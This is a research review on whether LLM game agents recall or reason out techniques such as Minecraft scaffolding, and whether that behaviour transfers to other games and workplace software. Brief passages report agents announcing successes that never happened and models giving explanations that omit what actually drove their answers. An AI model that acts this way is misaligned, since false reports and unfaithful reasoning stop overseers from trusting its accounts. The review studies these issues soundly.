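| Model | Best moves, ordinary game | Best moves, disguised game | Summaries naming tic-tac-toe in the disguised game |
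|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 25.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game least often and played best, so its good moves probably didn't depend on recognising tic-tac-toe. The other two models played worse when the game was disguised, perhaps because they could no longer use remembered positions, or because adding larger numbers gave them more chances to make a mistake. Rada and Lisý acknowledge that the disguises do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall. A model that recognises the disguised game can still use remembered strategies, perhaps without naming the game. The models also wrote more before each move as the disguises got harder, so some may have made up for unfamiliar rules with extra work.

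The choice of new names also matters. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports on 35 games whose terms the researchers replaced with placeholders, dictionary words or random strings. When models had to work out the state of the game several steps ahead, they did only slightly worse with the new names, which suggests that they didn't need to have seen the game descriptions before. They did worst with dictionary words, probably because the words' ordinary meanings conflicted with the rules. Renaming dirt "water" in a Minecraft experiment might therefore confuse an agent that reasons well, so random strings would be safer.

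Renaming does expose recall in other tasks. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested whether models could predict the output of computer programs. Some of their answers matched memorised outputs too closely to be explained by chance. After the researchers renamed the variables and functions, such matches became much rarer and often disappeared. But accuracy also fell in cases where the models' individual reasoning steps still looked sound. If scaffolding became rarer after a change of names, that would therefore suggest recall but not prove it.

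In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) tested whether agents would build a tool that nobody had mentioned. They argue that Minecraft is a poor place to study this kind of discovery because agents may already know about the game. Voyager, for example, knew from GPT-4's training that zombies drop rotten flesh. Their game takes place in a vault with nine to eleven locked doors. Searching a door yields a random key and a piece of material. An agent can keep searching until it has every key, or it can combine the right two materials into a machine that produces the key to any door. The game replaces every object's name with random letters, so an agent can't infer anything from the names.

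The researchers split the agent's success rate S into parts:

S = C × R × E + G.

C is the chance that the agent gathers the right materials, R the chance that it then builds the machine, E the chance that it wins after building it, and G the chance that it wins without it. Each model played 180 times. Larger models generally won more often but did not always build more machines. Claude Opus 4.8 built fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap came from R, meaning that Opus more often had the right materials but did not combine them.

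A second experiment suggests why. Models had to solve long divisions and could call several tools with meaningless names, one of which returned the answer. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, found that tool 29% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter model found it 2% of the time. The larger model solved 157 of 180 problems without using a tool. When the prompt stated that exactly one tool could solve the problem, the larger model found it 60% of the time.

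So an agent that doesn't build scaffolding may be able to, but rely more on another method. A single sentence can also make a rare behaviour common, even without explaining how to do it. The experiments used small models, with their reasoning mode switched off for the division task, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current leading models. The vault also tests experimentation more than inference, because an agent can't deduce which two materials make the machine, whereas a Minecraft agent can work out from the rules that a stack of blocks will hold it up.

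*Mars* (2024) uses a game closer to Minecraft. It alters the terrain, survival rules and crafting requirements of Crafter, a simpler survival game. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), an agent tested in Mars, faced changes such as tables that required two diamonds to craft. An agent that relies on the ordinary recipes fails until it learns the new ones. One could add a height problem to such a world and make the usual solution useless, for example by having dirt crumble when someone stands on it. To succeed, an agent would have to discover which other material could hold its weight.

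How well current agents would do is uncertain. *Schema* (2026) reports that on tests where agents must learn a completely new environment, the strongest models still do worse than people. Its own agent writes the rules it has inferred as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan experiments. With this harness, the agent reached human-level performance in several new environments. Agents can therefore work out rules they could not have recalled, but this ability may depend on a harness that makes them test their ideas.

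### What stated reasoning adds

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this text helps show whether a model recalled a behaviour or worked it out only if what the model writes has some connection to what it does. During the dragon run, for example, auratian wrote that the crystals kept healing the dragon, then proposed the dirt pillars.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests this connection with agents that managed log files, some of them locked. The researchers made pairs of task histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had the model write its reasoning for each. Then they gave each history the reasoning written for the other.

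| Model | Reasoning supplied | Moved the file when locked | Moved the file when unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Its own | 4 | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Written for the other history | 39 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) | Its own | 7 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) | Written for the other history | 12 | 7 |

Qwen3-8B followed the written reasoning even when the task history contradicted it. Qwen3.5-9B changed in the same direction, but the numbers are small. Without any written reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 98 of the 104 pairs. So in these tasks, the written reasoning was part of what caused the action.

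The agent's written reasoning may not have been the whole cause of its behaviour. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' explanations can leave out an important influence. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. An agent building a wall might similarly add scaffolding because of a hint in the prompt, but give the wall's height as the reason. The models in that study are old, but the log-file experiment does not rule out a similar omission. Swapping the reasoning can show that an agent acts on what it wrote, but it cannot show why the agent wrote it.

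A model can also recall a reason together with a technique. Minecraft guides explain why players build pillars, so a message like "I need to stack dirt to get up there" might come straight from training. A message that compares the height of the particular wall with the builder's reach would be better evidence that the model worked the technique out, especially if the agent wrote it before placing the first block. An explanation the agent gives when asked afterwards is weaker evidence, because the model can make up a sensible reason for anything it has done.

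APT would suit a swap experiment because its model writes a layout synopsis before the code. Researchers could request the same tower twice, once for a builder that walks and once for a builder that flies, and then exchange the two synopses before the model writes the code. If scaffolding appeared only with the synopsis written for the walking builder, the model would have decided on it while planning the building. If it appeared only when the request described a walking builder, the model would have decided on it while writing the code. If it appeared in every version, neither the synopsis nor the builder's need for scaffolding would have made much difference.

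### Evidence from inside the model

A more direct approach is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish evidence about what a model does, what information its activations contain, and whether the model uses that information. To look for information, researchers usually train a probe, a small program that predicts a particular fact from the activations. A powerful enough probe may work out the fact itself rather than find it in the activations. Even if the activations do contain the fact, it may not influence the output, so researchers also alter the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

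In the best-known example, researchers trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could still read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position but not in the real one. It had evidently learned to keep track of the game and used that information to choose its moves.

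There is also evidence of planning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, its activations contained candidate rhyme words before it began the second line. When researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted a different one, the model wrote a different second line to fit the change.

The same method could be used on a builder. Researchers would look for activity in the model that tracks whether the next block is out of reach, then change it to indicate that the block is reachable. If the model stopped adding scaffolding, it had been responding to the need. If the scaffolding depended only on activity associated with the word "tower", it was probably a habit. Barrie and Törnberg suggest two other ways to investigate recall: sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activity into features that are easier to interpret, and measurements of how predictable a prompt is to the model,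 which can indicate that it has seen similar text before. None of these methods alone would distinguish inventing a technique from applying a remembered one, because a model can recognise a need and still meet it with a technique it remembers.

No published study appears to have examined a model's internal activity to determine whether it recalled an unprompted game strategy or worked it out. In their October 2026 survey of the evidence, van Duijn and colleagues list a few behavioural studies of world models in interacting agents, but no studies of the internal activity behind them. This is partly because most of the reported cases come from proprietary models that outsiders can't inspect. Google DeepMind could examine Gemini 4 Argon's internal activity at the moment it proposed the dirt pillars, if the company kept the full prompts. Outsiders could start with an open-weight model and APT's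 published prompts.

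## Whether the behaviour carries over to other tasks, models and games

An agent that once worked out that it needed scaffolding might not do so again. The claim that this behaviour generalises can mean anything from "the agent would do this again in the same world" to "the agent would show similar initiative in an office", and each version needs its own evidence.

### Six meanings of "it generalises"

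| Claim | Evidence it requires | What could still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour recurs in the same task | A count over many fresh runs in one world | That world may favour it, for example by having no hill to build from |
| It recurs in new worlds | Runs on maps with different terrain and materials | The agent may associate scaffolding with one kind of building |
| It recurs with other buildings | Tall and low buildings, with scaffolding mainly where the agent needs it | The behaviour may depend on one model or one harness |
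| It recurs with another model or harness | Each model in each harness, on the same tasks | All the models may have read the same Minecraft guides |
| It recurs in another game | A game with a similar obstacle but different controls, objects and published advice | Games may share conventions that other work lacks |
| It recurs outside games | Work tasks with a comparable need, and a definition of the behaviour fixed in advance | One kind of work may not represent others |

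Researchers don't always measure how often a behaviour occurs in one setup before looking for it in another. Fu and colleagues reported scaffolding with a different model and harness from Chen and Gao's, but neither group published how often it appeared in its own setup. Because both the model and the harness changed, comparing the two reports can't show which change matters. Separating their effects would require running each model with each harness.

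How often a behaviour occurs in one setting may not show how often it occurs in another. If an agent builds scaffolding in 30 of 50 runs on a flat map, the rate on that map is fairly well known, but on a hilly map the same agent might always build from the slope instead. Results also can't be assumed to carry over between models, since GPT and Claude teams reacted differently to the same broken tool in Bed Wars.

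### OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known follow-up test of surprising behaviour in a game. Teams of one to three agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. Before each search, the hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned nothing directly for doing so.

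The agents started with no knowledge of the game and learned by trial. Their tactics developed in six stages:

1. Seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes.
3. After about 100 million, seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. Some 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
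5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
6. Hiders began locking every spare box before they built.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Riding a box worked only because the simulation let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. A tactic like this depends on a quirk of one game, so it is unlikely to appear in others.

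The researchers then trained the agents further on five new tasks in the same kind of simulated world, and compared them with agents that had no earlier training and agents that had earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the agents trained to explore |
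| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent had to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as untrained agents, but slightly slower learning |

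Shelter construction is the task most like the hiders' fort-building, yet experience of hide-and-seek gave no advantage there. The researchers also tested agents saved at each of the six stages. On the two construction tasks, agents from the first stage, when none of them yet used tools, did about as well as agents from later stages, so tool use was probably not what helped with the blueprints. But on lock and return, agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first, which suggests that their memory had improved. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents reused what they had learned about perceiving their surroundings, and that reusing the skills themselves was much harder.

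The agents coped better with small changes to hide-and-seek than with new tasks, where their results were mixed. Without further training, they could play with a few more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had met before, and the hiders' scores fell only gradually.

Baker and colleagues also report that fewer stages appeared when they varied the training worlds less, but their figures suggest a narrower conclusion. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one player and the number and shape of the boxes never changed. The number of stages fell only without walls, to four when team sizes varied and two when each team had one player. Removing the walls reduced variety, but it also removed something to hide behind and build against, so reduced variety may not fully explain the drop.

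### Learning by trial and arriving with a trained model

The hide-and-seek agents were not trained on text, so they could not have recalled ramps from a guide. They learned each tactic during training, and the researchers could see roughly when. A language-model agent already has knowledge of ramps, walls and dirt pillars when it starts playing, so it can use scaffolding on its first attempt, whereas the hide-and-seek agents needed tens of millions of games to learn to build a shelter. Its model's parameters normally stay fixed during a run, and only its prompt, memory and saved programs change.

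Transfer is harder to test in language-model agents than in the hide-and-seek agents. If a hide-and-seek agent did well in a new task from the start, its earlier training would be the obvious explanation. But a language-model agent that stacks blocks in two different games may have read about both, rather than carried anything over from one to the other. Researchers also lack the most useful comparison group from 2019, because they can't easily obtain an equally capable language model that has never come across scaffolding.

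A language model can connect situations that look nothing alike if the same words describe them. For example, "put something temporary under it" applies to a wall, a shelf or a bridge. The mixed results of 2019 are therefore a poor reason to expect equally weak transfer from today's agents. New studies can still use the same procedure of choosing new tasks, adding comparison groups and checking whether the striking behaviour was what helped.

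### What building tests measure

Several tests now cover many different buildings, so they might seem to show whether scaffolding recurs from one to the next. Lee and colleagues published the MineCEraft benchmark in August 2026. Wei, Lin and colleagues described an earlier test in *MineAnyBuild* (2025). *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated robot arm to stack cubes that can slide, tip and fall.

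| Test | Tasks | Best result | What the score covers | Can the task require temporary blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCEraft | 723 building requests | GPT-5 mini, 39.6% of tasks | The finished building, the order of work and the path between blocks | No, because a command places blocks instantly |
| MineAnyBuild | About 4,000, roughly half of them questions about pictures | GPT-4o, 41.02 out of 100 | A blueprint, or an answer to a question | No, because software builds from the blueprint |
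| BuilderBench | 51 arrangements of cubes | Gemini 3 Flash, 2 of the 27 hard ones | The final positions of the cubes | Yes, in some tasks |

None of the three counts scaffolding.

MineCEraft's requests range from a single wall to arched bridges, domes and a nine-storey frame. To pass a task, a building must meet every pass-or-fail requirement, including that no block floats in the air. Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.3% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 26.6% and Llama 4 Scout 0.4%. Two construction engineers who also played Minecraft solved about 90% of a 25-task subset. All four models tested are older than those in the dragon hunt and the Bed Wars contest, so current agents can probably build more reliably.

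In these results, success with one request was also a poor predictor of success with another. Models asked for the largest possible cabin from 56 planks often found the best answer, a hollow cube (4³ − 2³ = 56), which neither engineer found. But models also produced bridges with floating blocks, and roofs on badly placed columns.

Small changes to the harness also affected behaviour. When Lee and colleagues deleted the instruction "Be very brief in your responses" from the system prompt and repeated the 25-task subset, scores for building in a sensible order rose by 20 to 40 percentage points for all four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 60% to 100%, though it also left more blocks unsupported. Few tasks in the subset test the order of work, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain. Even so, planning behaviour that can change this much when one sentence is removed needs to be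 tested in each new harness.

The full benchmark's scores for building order are also hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than GPT-5 mini on individual instructions but lower on whole tasks (66.7% against 98.1%). A whole task should be at least as hard to pass as its separate instructions, so the two models' figures are probably swapped in one of the sets.

An agent in MineCEraft has no practical reason to build scaffolding. The harness adds blocks with a game command, so the agent can build at any height without climbing, and the prompt includes an instruction to assume that a 3D printer might make the structure in real life. Scaffolding could lower the score, since a dirt pillar left beside a stone wall would fail a check that every block is stone. Finding no scaffolding in these logs would therefore not be evidence against the claim that agents build it when they need it.

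The benchmark could be a good test of that claim if researchers repeated the same requests with a character that has to walk and reach, told the model so, and compared the number of temporary blocks in the two sets of logs.

MineAnyBuild is less suitable. The models it tests describe a building as a three-dimensional grid of block types, which software then copies into the game. Because the grid shows only the finished building, it cannot record a block that was placed and later removed. The top-scoring models, all from 2024 and early 2025, scored within half a point of one another.

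### Temporary supports in BuilderBench

BuilderBench comes closest to testing the idea behind scaffolding. Its temporary blocks support overhanging cubes, which could otherwise fall, until the rest of the structure holds them up. In Minecraft, most blocks stay where a player puts them, so scaffolding instead helps the builder reach high places.

One task is to build a leaning tower of seven cubes, with two more on the floor beside it. The cubes are four centimetres wide, and some have to sit two centimetres further out than the cube below. This puts their centre of gravity directly above the edge, where a slight nudge will tip them. In the researchers' solution, the robot puts a spare cube under the overhang, adds cubes on the inner side as counterweights and then removes the support. It repeats this with a taller support for the next layers. The system prompt explains the physics and the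 robot's commands but does not mention supports, so an agent that used one would have come up with the idea unprompted.

Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some agents had three attempts at each structure and wrote notes on their mistakes between attempts. These agents solved over 90% of the easy tasks, most of which only require putting cubes in the right places. The best of them solved two of the 27 hard tasks.

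*AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 failed to build the leaning structure. After a collapse, the agent wrote that cubes overlapping by only half their width were risky. But it attributed the collapse to the gripper hitting the tower, and planned to change its grip and build from the bottom up again. It did not consider a temporary support, though scaffolding must have appeared many times in its training data. Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Claude model, reportedly used scaffolding in CraftUtopia. These reports suggest that a technique used in Minecraft may not appear when the materials and the purpose change.

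The comparison is loose, because the models, harnesses and goals all differed, and each BuilderBench agent had only one run per task. The robot arm also adds difficulties, but clumsiness with it can't be the whole explanation, since agents successfully placed up to nine cubes in easier structures. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Even if an agent succeeded at the leaning tower, its score would be only indirect evidence. The final positions do not show how the agent reached them, and agents can hold a cube in the air with the gripper. Researchers would have to check the log for a cube that carried weight and then moved.

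### Skill in unfamiliar games

Some agents carry general skill into games they have not trained on. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent built on a Gemini model. The agent watches the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It learned from recordings of people playing a range of games, then through reinforcement learning. Its developers excluded the survival game ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft, from this training. For comparison, they recruited people who played video games but had never played either of these.

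SIMA 2 did better than SIMA 1 in both Minecraft and ASKA. SIMA 1 had learned language only from annotated gameplay, while SIMA 2 also had Gemini's broad knowledge. This is good evidence that something useful carried over. However, although Minecraft was not in SIMA 2's game training, Gemini would already have been trained on a lot of writing about it, so ASKA is probably the cleaner test.

The tests also gave SIMA 2 explicit instructions, such as gathering wood, and some had time limits of only a few seconds. They measured whether the agent could follow instructions in a new environment, and it had little opportunity to devise its own strategy.

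Even in longer tasks, a success rate would not show whether an agent had reused a particular strategy. Suppose an agent finishes 45 of 50 towers in each of two games, using dirt pillars in one and ladders in the other. It has carried over its building skill but not its use of dirt pillars as scaffolding. Another agent might repeat the dirt-pillar strategy in a game where dirt crumbles, and fail the task. A more skilful agent may also use scaffolding less because it knows an easier way up.

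Smaller studies show that transfer between similar games can be uneven. *GameWAM* (2026) reports on a model trained to act in Minecraft and then run unchanged in VoxeLibre, a similar game. It succeeded in 85% of attempts to chop a tree and 80% of attempts to place a block, but only 10% of attempts to kill a cow. Even an agent that places blocks this well would still have to recognise when a pillar would help.

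*Odysseus* (2026) tests new levels and new games separately. Its agent trained on five levels of Super Mario Land, then showed signs of improvement in two tests, one on five other levels and one on all 32 levels of Super Mario Bros. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, draws the same distinction. It cites an agent that reached 80.0% and 83.6% on two side quests left out of its training, and classes this as success at new tasks in a familiar game.

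### From games to workplace software

Some researchers hope to learn from games how agents will behave at work. Civ50, for instance, compares the colony's fertiliser discussion to the way groups of coding agents stall.

When the model, the harness and the difficulty are similar, it is a reasonable first guess that agents will behave in other work much as they do in games. Agents in Civ50 sent messages and edited shared files, as agents do in many software projects. The dragon hunters were general coding agents whose standing instructions were the same for every environment, and some of their behaviour had little to do with Minecraft. In a game or an office, an agent can announce a success that never happened, and a broken tool poses much the same problem.

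Behaviour in a game may not carry over to other tasks, because the stakes in a game are lower. A Minecraft player who dies comes back, and players can rebuild a destroyed library in a few minutes, so an agent may take risks there that it would avoid with a company's data. Harnesses can encourage this risk-taking. The MINDcraft command for attacking another player, which Lee and colleagues reproduce, includes the reminder that "this is just a game and does not cause real life harm". An attack under that description would be weak evidence about how the agent treats coworkers. Developers also train models extensively on software tasks, and this training may produce habits that never appear in a game.

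An observer could also stretch the analogy to count a temporary test file, a copied database or a stopgap spreadsheet as scaffolding. Before looking at any work logs, researchers would need a definition as strict as the one for blocks, perhaps "a file that the agent creates, uses to complete a step it otherwise could not, and then deletes".

Training experiments provide some evidence both for and against transfer. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models in one environment at a time and tested them in others. TextCraft is a text game based on Minecraft's crafting recipes, BabyAI is a simple grid world, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. The table gives scores before and after training.

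| Training game | Model size (parameters) | Score in that game | Score in WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | 3 billion | 14.5 → 73.9 | 15.3 → 14.5 |
| TextCraft | 7 billion | 33.6 → 80.9 | 28.6 → 38.3 |
| BabyAI | 3 billion | 61.8 → 86.6 | 15.3 → 28.4 |
| BabyAI | 7 billion | 67.0 → 88.8 | 28.6 → 10.3 |

Every model improved greatly at the game it practised. In the shop, practice on TextCraft helped the larger model and slightly hurt the smaller one, while practice on BabyAI helped the smaller model and cut the larger one's score by almost two-thirds. Practice in a game can therefore help with software, but a large gain in the game did not predict whether the shop score would rise or fall.

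These are small, old models, and a simulated shop is much simpler than most office software. The experiment also tests whether training in a game improves later work, whereas Civ50's researchers want to know whether behaviour observed in a game predicts behaviour at work. *GlyphBench* (2026) also measures the effects of training, by testing models trained on text games with new versions of those games and with reasoning problems outside games.

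Researchers could test whether behaviour in a game predicts behaviour at work by giving the same models matched problems in both. For example, they could break a tool in Minecraft and another in an accounting program, then record how often each model diagnoses the fault, finds a way around it or gives up. If models that persist in the game also persist at work, the game has some predictive value. With ten models, the correlation between persistence in the two settings would have to be above about 0.63 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. The researchers would also have to control for general ability, because a stronger model may repair both tools just by being better at repairs.
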